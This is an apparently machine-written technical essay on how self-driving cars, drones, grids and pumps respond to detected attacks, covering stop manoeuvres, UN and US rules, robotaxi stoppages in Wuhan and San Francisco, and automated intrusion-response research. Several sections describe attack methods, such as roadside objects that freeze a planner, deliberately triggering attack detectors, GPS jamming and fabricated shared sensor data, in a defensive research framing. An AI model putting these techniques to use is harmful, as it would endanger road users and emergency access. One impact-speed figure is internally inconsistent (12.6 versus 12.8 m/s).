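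An in-lane stop can follow a bend, but its accuracy depends on how accurately the car can locate the lane. With every camera out of use, the car might steer by its gyroscope and wheel-speed sensors. On a straight road, a heading error of 1 degree would then move it 0.87 m sideways over the 50 m, just enough to cross the line. If its starting position could also be wrong by 30 cm, the heading error would have to stay below about 0.6 degrees to keep the car in its lane.

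Steering by a corrupted source can be worse than not steering. With the one-metre position error from the first lane example, an in-lane stop would leave the car with its left wheels over the line. A straight stop would keep the car in its lane if it was centred and parallel to the lane when the alarm came.

A shoulder stop takes longest. A comfortable sideways move of 3.5 m, accelerating and then decelerating at 1 m/s², takes 3.7 s. At 20 m/s the car travels 75 m in that time, and if it brakes only afterwards, the whole manoeuvre takes 8.7 s and 125 m. If there is another lane in between, a vehicle approaching in it at 30 m/s closes 37 m during the sideways move alone, so the car must detect vehicles far behind it. Although a shoulder stop is otherwise the safest manoeuvre, it could cause a collision if a perception attack hides a broken-down van on the shoulder.

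The contents list of ISO's final draft standard includes a change of manoeuvre type, which an attacked car may well need. If the car's rear radar becomes suspect on the way to the shoulder, it can change to an in-lane stop. But stopping halfway across the lane line would block two lanes, so the car should check the sensors it needs before it leaves its lane. In 2019, the consortium asked standards bodies to set criteria for when a car should abandon parking and stop in its path instead.

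After the car stops, it has to stay stopped. The consortium expects designs to hold the vehicle without electrical power. If the car has been attacked, it is equally important that a compromised computer cannot release the brake.

### Braking the drifting car

The car from the timing example is travelling at 20 m/s, pointing 2 degrees off the direction of its lane, with 0.85 m between its side and the line. If it brakes at 4 m/s² from the first moment of the drift without correcting its heading, the result is

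```
time to stop          20 / 4              = 5.0 s
distance to stop      20² / (2 × 4)       = 50 m
sideways movement     50 × sin 2°         = 1.7 m
past the line         1.7 − 0.85          = 0.9 m
```

The car crosses the line after 1.4 s, only 0.2 s later than if it hadn't braked, and stops with half its width in the next lane. Braking harder helps little, because to stop before the line the car would have to brake at 8.2 m/s² from the start, close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road.

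In practice the alarm takes time. In the next table, it comes 0.5 s into the drift, and the brakes respond 0.15 s later.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Sideways movement | Position relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 19 m | 0.66 m | 0.19 m inside |
| 15 m/s | 38 m | 1.32 m | 0.47 m over |
| 20 m/s | 63 m | 2.20 m | 1.35 m over |
| 30 m/s | 132 m | 4.61 m | 3.76 m over |

With this delay, braking alone keeps the car in its lane only at speeds below about 11.6 m/s (42 km/h). BSI's urban shuttle can reasonably stop at once, but a car on a fast road also has to steer.

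Steering and braking together solve the problem. The car has drifted 0.45 m by the time it responds, and a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² stops the drift within another 0.12 m. The combined demand on the tyres is about 4.5 m/s², which a dry road easily supports. But the car then has only 0.27 m to spare for the rest of the stop, so it must either align with the lane to within about a third of a degree or steer back towards the centre. If it has a record of the correct heading from before the attack, it can use a gyroscope to work out how far to turn on a straight road, but on a bend it needs to detect the lane.

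### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads with a driver on board. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The manoeuvre may begin immediately after a severe failure of the system or vehicle. A detected attack is not a separate trigger. The regulation does require that cyberattacks not impair the system, which manufacturers must prove under UN Regulation 155.

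The newer UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in general, including cars without a driver. The UN's vehicle forum approved it on 24 June 2026, and officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027, according to the AFP report *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* in The Korea Herald. It is not yet law because member states of the underlying agreement can still object. They have six months to do so under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

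According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company Autocrypt, a car under this regulation must fall back to a mitigated risk condition if, for example, a required fallback user doesn't respond. The accompanying draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, sorts driving performance into nominal, critical and failure situations, with no separate category for attacks. Autocrypt describes the rules as consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and documented safety case than on fixed pass/fail tests, so an assessor could ask how the car responds to an attack alarm, but there is no standard answer.

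Regulation 155 deals directly with attacks. It requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, equip its vehicles with measures that detect and prevent attacks, and monitor and respond to threats. The required response is organisational, and the manufacturer must complete it within a reasonable time, so a software update a week later can satisfy the requirement. The regulation does not set a manoeuvre or a deadline for a car that detects an attack at 20 m/s. The Council of the EU's list of regulations up for amendment in June 2026 includes Regulation 157 but not Regulation 155.

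In the United States, federal law requires manufacturers to certify their own vehicles against safety standards. None of these standards sets a fallback manoeuvre for automated driving. The rulemaking updates that the regulator NHTSA (2026) reported to Congress in March concern lighting, wipers, defrosters and gear selection in vehicles without manual controls. The US voted for a counterpart to the new UN regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, but according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country must adopt such a text into its own law before it takes effect there. The carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supported the vote but opposes any version that conflicts with self-certification, and quotes NHTSA's statement that the data and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist".

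California goes further. Its Vehicle Code requires an autonomous car to alert its operator to a failure and to be able to stop completely if the operator doesn't take over. The state's 2018 deployment rules, which it began to revise in 2025, also require manufacturers to certify that their technology meets industry standards for detecting and responding to cyberattacks and false control commands. Of these texts, the deployment rules come closest to requiring the car itself to respond to an attack, but they leave the response to industry standards, and the ISO standard on stopping doesn't specify what should trigger a stop.

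| Rule | After a failure | After a detected attack |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Takeover request or automatic stop | No separate response |
| UN Regulation 185 (pending) | Fallback to a mitigated risk condition | Cybersecurity follows Regulation 155 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Not its subject | Response by the manufacturer, no set manoeuvre |
| US federal standards | No set manoeuvre | No set manoeuvre |
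| California rules | Complete stop if nobody takes over | Certified ability to respond, no set manoeuvre |

An attack therefore leads to a legally required stop mainly when it also looks like a failure. A jammed sensor that sends no data will probably qualify, but a working camera may not when a printed patch hides a lorry from the software, even if a separate detector has found the patch. Manufacturers can close this gap themselves by treating a credible attack alarm as a severe failure. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that a car remain able to make a controlled stop at every point of its trip, including when it is attacked on the way to a parking place. Stopping from 120 km/h with braking at 4 m/s² takes 8.3 s and 139 m, and the brakes, power and steering must stay available throughout.

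### Machines that cannot stop

All these definitions assume that a stationary vehicle is fairly safe. If a quadrotor stops its motors at a height of 50 m, it hits the ground about 3.2 s later at a speed of 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. A fixed-wing aircraft needs forward speed to stay in the air. For these aircraft, the nearest equivalent of a stop is a maintainable state, such as hovering for a quadrotor or circling at constant height for a fixed-wing drone.

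An aircraft holding such a state can still drift. A drone flying at 25 m/s and banked at 20 degrees circles with a radius of about 175 m. If its GPS position is false and a 5 m/s wind is blowing, the circle drifts 3 km in ten minutes, perhaps over a town or into controlled airspace. The drone needs either another position source, such as a camera that tracks the ground, or a time limit on circling.

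Fuel or battery charge sets a second limit. Suppose a drone has 20 minutes of charge left, needs 6 minutes to reach a landing site and land, and keeps 2 minutes in reserve. It can circle for at most 12 minutes while its software or an operator works out which sensors are giving false readings. The drifting car has far less time than this, but a parked car has no such limit. An aircraft's recovery plan must therefore include a landing that begins while the aircraft can still reach a suitable site.

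If the aircraft can no longer hold a safe state, it may have to end the flight deliberately. A parachute reduces the force of the impact, but the aircraft can no longer control where it lands. From 100 m, a descent at 5 m/s takes 20 s, during which a 5 m/s wind carries the drone 100 m. That drift is acceptable over farmland but dangerous beside a motorway, so deciding whether to deploy the parachute requires a position estimate that is trustworthy, even if it is rough.

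Power grids also have to keep running, so their equivalent of a safe stop is to serve less demand while keeping supply and demand balanced. If demand is 1,000 MW and supply falls to 900 MW, operators can disconnect 100 MW of less critical demand and keep hospitals supplied. But if an attacker has falsified the measurements and supply is really 1,000 MW, the same action causes a needless blackout and leaves the grid with 100 MW too much supply. Operators therefore need an independent check before they disconnect anyone, such as the grid's frequency, which falls when supply is short and rises when there is too much.

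For a syringe pump, the right response depends on the drug. Stopping a painkiller for a few minutes is usually safer than risking an overdose. If the drug maintains the patient's blood pressure, stopping may be as dangerous as pumping too fast. The pump should then continue at the last rate a clinician confirmed, within a fixed upper limit, and alert a nurse.

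## When stopping causes harm or is what the attacker wants

A car, unlike an aircraft, can stop almost anywhere. This suggests a simple rule for a car that suspects an attack: stop whenever in doubt. The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. A stationary car has no kinetic energy, so it can do little harm.
2. A car can always reach a stop.
3. Stops are rare, so their total cost is small.
4. Stops are independent of each other, so few cars will be stationary in the same place at the same time.

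If all four hold, stopping costs almost nothing and even a slight suspicion justifies it. More generally, let p be the probability that driving on would cause an accident, C the harm from that accident and S the expected harm from stopping. Stopping is the better choice if

```
p × C > S
```

Suppose C is 100 units. If S is 0.1 on a quiet side street, the car should stop there when p exceeds 0.1%. If S is 20 in a motorway lane, it should stop only when p exceeds 20%. The simple rule treats S as nearly zero everywhere.

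Four driverless taxi incidents show how large S can become. The Cruise crash of 2023 and the two San Francisco stoppages of 2025 and 2026 were not attacks. Police attributed the fourth, in Wuhan, to a system malfunction.

### Stationary cars in fast traffic

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, China. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some people were stuck inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police said nobody was hurt.

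Stopping in moving traffic can make a collision more severe. If a car travelling at 25 m/s hits one travelling at 20 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s. If the car in front is stationary, the closing speed is 25 m/s and the collision releases up to 25 times as much energy. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology news site, mentions several rear-end collisions in Wuhan in which drivers couldn't avoid the stopped cars.

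Braking is risky too. When Cruise recalled its driving software in 2024, it acknowledged that unexpected braking may make a close-following road user more likely to hit the car from behind (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*). Stopping at a kerb does little harm, but stopping in a fast lane can be more dangerous than driving on with one suspect sensor.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. An investigation by the engineering firm Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). But the software then lost track of her. Most of her body was outside the lidar's view, and the car's left wheel ran over her before the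 car stopped, according to Carrier Management (2024). The car could have stayed where it was, but it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), a distance taken from NHTSA's official account.

According to Cruise's recall filing, which NHTSA published, the software was designed to either pull out of traffic or remain stationary after a collision, depending on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, and NHTSA warned in the recall notice that moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

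This car stopped without difficulty. The harm came from moving again to reach what would normally have been a better stopping place. A rule to stop when in doubt would not have prevented this, because the software represented the collision incorrectly without registering any uncertainty.

Staying put was right here, but it left passengers in the middle of fast traffic on the Wuhan ring road. The right choice depends on what is beside, behind and underneath the car, and a perception attack can falsify that information. After an impact, a car should therefore move only if it has positive evidence that the space around its wheels is clear. Detecting no pedestrian is not enough if part of that space is outside the detector's view.

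### Stopped cars that cannot leave

On 4 July 2026, around a dozen cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) attributes this to crowds, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures. Some cars were stuck for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to clear the cars, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026).

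The incident shows that a stop in the road can get worse with time, though it is weak evidence of how well the cars drove, because human drivers were stuck in the same jam. A stationary robotaxi still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these draw 3 kW and the battery has 6 kWh left, the battery will be empty in two hours. After that the car can't move aside even if the road clears, so a car that stops in a live lane should keep enough charge to reach the kerb.

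### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

If each car stops once in 1,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day would average 10 stops a day. For a city, that would probably be tolerable if the stops were spread over the day and across different streets.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

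The figure of 7,000 is hard to interpret because Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how many cars got stuck or for how long. A fleet could cross thousands of junctions and still block dozens of others.

A backlog can form quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they handle 40 a minute. On a normal day 15 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a blackout raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. The queue eventually stops growing, but only because much of the fleet is already stationary and waiting cars don't make new requests.

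### Why stops are not independent

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo's San Francisco fleet has about 1,000 cars. Suppose a fault keeps each car stopped 0.1% of the time, so that on average one car is stopped at any moment. If the faults were independent, the chance of ten or more cars being stopped at once would be about one in 9 million. Faults in a real fleet aren't independent, because the cars run the same software and depend on the same remote workers and mobile networks. The December blackout, for example, also disrupted mobile networks.

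Even without a citywide failure, cars running the same software can repeatedly stop in the same place. In March 2026, residents of Culver City, California, saw Waymo cars repeatedly get stuck while turning right at one junction, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. The cause was unknown.

The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. On a road with two lanes in each direction, one stopped car blocks half the capacity in its direction, and a second beside it blocks the rest. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing one particular car first, which is difficult if the operator's system treats every car separately. He also suspects that companies in this industry are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too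 many, which could make delays longer than the shortage of workers alone would.

Wuhan may be an even clearer case. By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). According to the commentary by 凤凰网科技, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" stop in place. If so, every car followed its safety rule as designed, and this created a hazard on several main roads. A draft mandatory standard, completed in June 2026, requires Chinese driving systems to handle a lost connection by themselves, according to the same commentary. That would remove one common cause of stops, although a fault in the shared software could still stop every car.

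### More caution or more decisiveness

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

Two academic critics wanted stricter regulation, not just a software update. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in an article carried by Cyprus Mail that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. He called the blackout "a shot across the bow". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operation, including backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. Both think operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. California's Department of Motor Vehicles replied that it was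 already drafting rules for remote drivers and discussing emergency response with the companies.

City officials sharply criticised the stalled cars, according to Hoodline (2025). During the blackout, the city's emergency department had advised residents to stay at home, and officials wanted the streets clear for emergency crews. Stationary robotaxis hinder this, and Axios warns that hundreds of them could block rescuers after an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo says that it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to handle its cars and will revise its emergency procedures with the city. Training helps a fire crew move one car, but a crew on its way to a fire has no time to move twenty. Smith argues that first responders are already subsidising the industry with their work.

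Making cars more decisive also carries risks. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One car had also tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Nothing published links these failures to the changes made after the blackout. But police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout, so a car that crosses dark junctions more readily could drive past an officer's signal.

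Koopman's demand is therefore the most convincing of these responses. An operator can make its cars less cautious to reduce unnecessary stops, or more cautious to reduce dangerous driving, but only a test of the emergency would show whether the cars do the right thing when many need help at once.

### Objects that make a planner give up

An attacker can cause a stop without interfering with any sensor. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied a less conspicuous method, leaving ordinary objects such as cardboard boxes or bicycles beside the road. The car detects the objects correctly, so a check for false sensor data finds nothing wrong. The attack exploits the planner, the software that decides whether to drive on, stop or change lanes.

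PlanFuzz, a test program, places virtual objects around a simulated car in positions that shouldn't affect its driving decisions, such as entirely off the road. It then varies the positions, favouring those that bring the planner closest to abandoning its intended manoeuvre, and reports a flaw if the planner does abandon it. It found nine flaws in three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make a car stop permanently, and one could cause an emergency stop. The ninth let an attacker prevent lane changes just by driving close behind the car, which might then never reach its destination.

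One of the flaws is in the way Apollo checks whether its lane is wide enough. The planner adds a buffer of 0.4 m to each roadside object and compares the remaining width with the car's 2.11 m. Suppose there is a box just outside each edge of a lane 2.8 m wide:

```
actual gap between the boxes    2.8 m
gap after the buffers           2.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.0 m
width the planner requires      2.11 m
```

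The planner treats the lane as blocked, although the car would have about 34 cm to spare on each side. A single box would leave 2.4 m of width, and the car would drive on. It would also pass both boxes in a lane 3.5 m wide.

At a four-way stop, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier. It counts any bicycle within 5 m of the centre of a lane, even one parked off the road. In a simulation, two parked bicycles kept the car waiting indefinitely at an empty junction.

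Wan and colleagues also recorded lidar data from a real car driving along a 3.5 m lane past a cardboard box and a bin. Autoware's planner, which uses different rules from Apollo's, decided to stop in every frame. A person drove the car for safety, so the test confirms the planner's decision but not the full effect on traffic.

One of the nine flaws was probably a programming error. The other eight came from deliberately cautious settings, which makes them harder to fix. A buffer of 0.3 m would get the car past the two boxes, but a 0.3 m error in the car's position would use up the whole buffer. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the buffer to the speed, since a car moving at walking pace can safely pass much closer to a box than one at 20 m/s. This seems a good solution for static objects, but it doesn't help with the parked bicycles, because the planner wrongly predicts their movement.

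These results are from 2022 and concern open-source software, so they don't show that current commercial robotaxis have the same flaws. Wan and colleagues do cite a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than 10 minutes near traffic cones that didn't block its way. It called for remote help twice, which made things worse, but there is no official explanation of the cause. The 2026 *AutoAgent0* tests showed that the conflict between safety and progress remains.

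A human driver could end most of these stops in seconds by driving past the boxes. An attacker who can keep a driverless car stationary could damage a rival company's reputation or, as Wan and colleagues point out, block the road outside a fire station.

### Why a sensitive detector can help the attacker

The other way to induce a stop is to set off the car's attack detector on purpose. This is easier than most of the attacks the detector is meant to catch, because crude, inconsistent signals are enough to trigger it. The attacker doesn't need the precision and continuity that are hard to achieve in most published attacks.

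Making the detector more sensitive makes it even easier for an attacker to force a stop. In the earlier CUSUM example, a pothole that disturbed three readings set off the detector at its lower threshold. If every alarm leads to a stop, an attacker who can disturb the speed sensor as strongly as the pothole did needs to do so for only 0.15 s to make the car stop. Doubling the threshold raises this to just 0.3 s.

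The designer can't solve this by adjusting the threshold alone, since a higher threshold lets larger stealthy attacks go undetected. A better approach is to separate the alarm from the decision to stop. A sensitive alarm can make the car isolate the suspect sensor and compare the others, which does little harm if the alarm is false. A stop in a live lane has a large S, so it should require stronger evidence, such as disagreement between several independent sensors or loss of the view ahead. An attacker who can disturb only one sensor then can't stop the car, unless that sensor is the only one covering the road ahead. In that case, driving on would be more dangerous than stopping.

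A provoked alarm can also affect many cars. Suppose an attacker puts a GPS jammer beside a road where a robotaxi passes every minute. If each car stops for 10 minutes and then leaves, about ten cars are stopped near the jammer at any time. If the cars wait for the interference to end, 60 accumulate in an hour. Cars that can still find the lane with their cameras should drive out of the jammer's range before stopping.

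The operator has information that a single car lacks. Ten alarms from the same 200 m of road within ten minutes suggest a local cause, and the operator can send other cars by a different route. But a command that reaches every car is also a tempting target. Waymo was able to tell its whole San Francisco fleet to pull over, and an attacker who gained control of a similar channel could stop a fleet without deceiving any sensors. Cars should therefore check that such a command is authentic, and even if it is, each car should use its own sensors to choose where to stop.

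## Driving on in a degraded mode

A car that has isolated a corrupted sensor can sometimes continue safely if it slows down or avoids certain manoeuvres. This is a degraded mode, in which the car keeps operating with reduced speed, functions or permitted conditions. It avoids the harm of stopping in a bad place and makes it harder for an attacker to halt the car, but the car keeps moving with less information than normal.

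### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s on a motorway when an attacker corrupts its long-range radar. A fail-safe design puts the car in a state where the failure can do little harm, usually a stop on the shoulder. A fail-operational design keeps the function working, for example by switching to a second, unaffected radar, so the car can continue at 25 m/s. In a degraded mode, the car relies on its lidar, which might detect obstacles reliably only up to 40 m, so it has to slow down and leave the motorway. After a full recovery, the radar is trustworthy again and the car drives normally.

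These terms overlap because "fail-operational" describes a design and "degraded" describes a way of operating, so a fail-operational car may well use a degraded mode. A degraded mode can also serve as the target set of a recovery, for example "in its own lane at 16 m/s or less". Once the car meets that condition, it has recovered physically, although the attack on its radar continues.

The Connected Dependability Cage, the layered design by Aslam and colleagues, combines several of these responses. If one learned perception model contradicts the others, a voter excludes it and the car uses the rest. The next fallback is the simple lidar program described earlier. If the car still can't solve the problem, a remote operator can change its driving mode, order a stop or drive it. Because the voter follows the majority, a patch that fools two of three models may cause it to exclude the one that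 still detects the obstacle.

### Working out what the car may still do

The car can derive its restrictions in three steps:

1. It lists the functions that trusted sensors can still provide, such as finding the lane or detecting vehicles behind.
2. It works out which speeds, manoeuvres and roads those functions support.
3. It compares the result with the planned route and slows down, changes the route or stops.

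The list of what still works should contain functions rather than sensors, because a function may use several sensors and share them with other functions. A function shouldn't go back on the list just because software has restored a camera image, since the restored image may wrongly show an empty road.

The next table gives illustrative restrictions for a car that normally drives on all roads.

| Function lost | What the car can still use | Restriction |
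|---|---|---|
| GPS position | Cameras and lidar that find the lane | Only roads with clear markings or mapped landmarks |
| View to the side and rear | Forward view and lane position | No lane changes or merging |
| Long-range forward view | Lidar up to 40 m | At most 16 m/s, no motorways |
| Data from other cars | The car's own sensors | Lower speed before blind bends |
| All forward view | Lane position at best | No degraded mode, stop |

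The restrictions can conflict. A car without a rear view shouldn't change lanes, but it can't reach the exit from the left lane of a motorway without doing so. Slowing to 10.8 m/s among vehicles travelling at 30 m/s creates a closing speed of about 19 m/s, which is nearly as dangerous as stopping. The car therefore has to check that its restrictions allow it to drive all the way to a suitable place, not just for the next few seconds.

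### The speed limit set by sensing range

A car must be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects an obstacle. If R is that distance, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, the speed v must satisfy

```
v t + v² / (2a) ≤ R
v_max = −a t + √(a² t² + 2 a R)
```

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. With a range of 40 m, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², the limit is 16 m/s, because the car needs 8 m to react and 32 m to brake. With a range of 20 m, the limit is about 10.8 m/s.

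| Trusted range | 0.5 s, 4 m/s² | 1 s, 4 m/s² | 0.5 s, 2 m/s² (slippery road) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7.2 m/s | 5.8 m/s | 5.4 m/s |
| 20 m | 10.8 m/s | 9.3 m/s | 8.0 m/s |
| 40 m | 16.0 m/s | 14.3 m/s | 11.7 m/s |
| 80 m | 23.4 m/s | 21.6 m/s | 16.9 m/s |

Halving the range reduces the speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The one-second column is more realistic for slow software such as the original Autoware stack, which took about half a second just to reach a decision.

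The formula assumes a stationary obstacle. If a car is coming the other way on a single-track road at the same speed, each car has only half the distance to stop. A trusted range of 40 m then allows 10.8 m/s, the same as a range of 20 m with a stationary obstacle.

### If the attacker shortens the range unnoticed

The calculation is only as reliable as the value of R. Suppose the car drives at 16 m/s because its software assumes a range of 40 m, but an attack has cut the true range to 20 m. The car travels 8 m before braking and has 12 m left:

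```
impact speed = √(16² − 2 × 4 × 12) = 12.6 m/s
```

The vehicle hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h (12.8 m/s). With emergency braking at 8 m/s², it would still hit at 8 m/s. At 10.8 m/s, it would have stopped in time.

The car can monitor its range by recording how far away objects are when it first detects them. If a map shows bridge pillars and signs along the road but the lidar never detects one beyond 20 m, the software should reduce R to 20 m. This works against an attack that weakens the whole sensor, such as blurring, but not against a patch on a single lorry, because the car still detects everything else at the normal distance.

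Independent sensors give better protection. Suppose a camera detects obstacles at 60 m and a lidar at 40 m, and an attacker can blind either one but not both. If the car brakes for anything that either sensor detects, it always has at least 40 m of warning, so 16 m/s is safe even if the car can't tell which sensor is under attack. But the car will also brake for a phantom obstacle in either sensor, which gives an attacker another way to make it stop.

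### Choosing a response automatically

According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), most vehicle security systems raise an alert and let a human operator or an external system choose the response. If an attack uses false messages from other vehicles, the car has about 100 ms to block each message before it reaches the driving software. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that most work separates detection from control, offers only a few fixed responses, or has no good way to involve a human.

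Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, describe a system that chooses for itself from a list of 33 responses, such as using a redundant source, restarting a device, isolating it, or entering a "safe mode". The list is organised by what the attack does, for example falsify information or make a component unavailable, so that the system can also respond to unfamiliar attacks. It then scores the attack and each possible response:

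```
impact of attack  I = w_S S + w_F F + w_O O + w_P P + w_E E
cost of response  c = w_A A + w_Perf Perf
```

The first four letters stand for harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, and E stands for the driving situation. A and Perf measure how much the response reduces availability and performance. Each takes the value 0, 1, 10 or 100, and the w's are weights that experts set in advance. In the prototype, E depends only on speed. It is 0 below 30 km/h, 1 from 30 km/h, 10 from 50 km/h and 100 from 75 km/h.

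Hamad and colleagues compared three selection rules. Each picks one response at a time and moves on to another if the first isn't possible, for instance because there is no spare sensor.

| Rule | What it chooses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum benefit | The most beneficial response that costs less than the attack's impact | Often picks responses that aren't possible, which takes extra rounds |
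| Minimum cost | The cheapest response, under the same limit | Repeats a response that has just failed |
| Weighted sum | The best balance of cost and benefit | May choose a response that costs more than the attack |

The second weakness arises because the system lowers a response's benefit score after a failure, but the minimum-cost rule ignores benefit. After a success, the system randomly changes the weights by up to 20% so that an attacker can't easily predict the next response.

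In one test, an attacker manipulated a car's acceleration through its front camera while the car was travelling at 70 km/h. The maximum-benefit and weighted-sum rules both chose safe mode. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the slowest rule took 30 ms on average to choose a response. That is fast enough for a car, but the system must then carry out the response and wait to see whether the detector still reports an attack. If each check took one second, a car at 70 km/h would travel 58 m during three failed attempts.

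The scoring handles speed crudely. Suppose all weights are 1, an attack scores 10 each for safety and operation, and a full stop carries a penalty of 100. At 74 km/h the impact is 30, so the rule forbids the stop. At 75 km/h the impact is 120, and the rule allows it. The penalty is the same in a side street as in the fast lane, although the real harm from stopping differs enormously. A designer could partly correct this by allowing a stop only when a safe stopping place is within reach. Hamad and colleagues also assume that the detector is reliable and gives no false alarms, which is generous given the detectors described earlier.

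In *Intrusion Response System for In-Vehicle Networks*, Yoon, Soon and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses how a car responds to attacks on its internal network. The car has to reach its destination by a deadline while an attacker floods the network, injects false engine or gear messages, or sends random data. The program chooses only among responses that suit the detected attack, such as limiting the message rate or blocking a sender. Compared with random responses or none, it reduced the share of successful attacks by up to 60% and increased the share of completed missions by up to 70%.

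Those are weak baselines, so the result mainly shows that choosing sensibly works better than choosing at random. The program is rewarded for reducing successful attacks at low cost, with no separate penalty for a collision. One of its options is a software update, which seems unlikely to help a car already in trouble.

*RobResilience* (2026), a framework for robots, comes closer to specifying when a machine may carry on. It lets the robot continue during an attack if no critical device is compromised and the total degradation stays within a limit. Otherwise, it tries every combination of compromised devices to find a set it could neutralise to restore both conditions. If there is none, the robot halts. The maximum number of combinations doubles with each additional compromised device, from 32 for five devices to about a million for 20.

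A limit on total degradation can allow dangerous combinations of failures. Suppose the loss of the left camera and the loss of the left radar each add 0.2, and the limit is 0.5. The total would be only 0.4, so the machine could continue even though it could no longer detect anything on its left. This is another reason to base the decision on which functions the machine can still perform.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which a small-scale car kept driving after an attack. Its software was tampered with after 10 s, backup perception took over, and the car stopped correctly at a stop sign at 20 s without an emergency halt. It was travelling at about 0.33 m/s, so it covered only about 3 m between the attack and the sign. The test demonstrates the principle but provides little evidence about driving at 16 m/s.

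### When the missing view belongs to other cars

Some experimental cars share what their sensors detect, so each car can learn about objects hidden behind a lorry or a building. An attacker who controls one participating car can send false data with a valid identity, so checking the sender's identity doesn't reveal the attack.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied an attack that shifts a real vehicle's apparent position by at most 0.5 m per frame. Over several frames, the tracking and prediction software can turn these shifts into a false lane change. In closed-loop simulations, shifting a vehicle towards the attacked car's lane caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios. Shifting an approaching vehicle away increased the collision risk in 40%. The attacker needs to know the perception model, which is plausible if all the cars use the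 same one.

Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. A new defence that examines the vehicles most relevant to the car's plans detected 58 to 84%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applied to every frame at 10 frames a second, the defence would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Dropping the shared data after each alarm would then make that data nearly useless.

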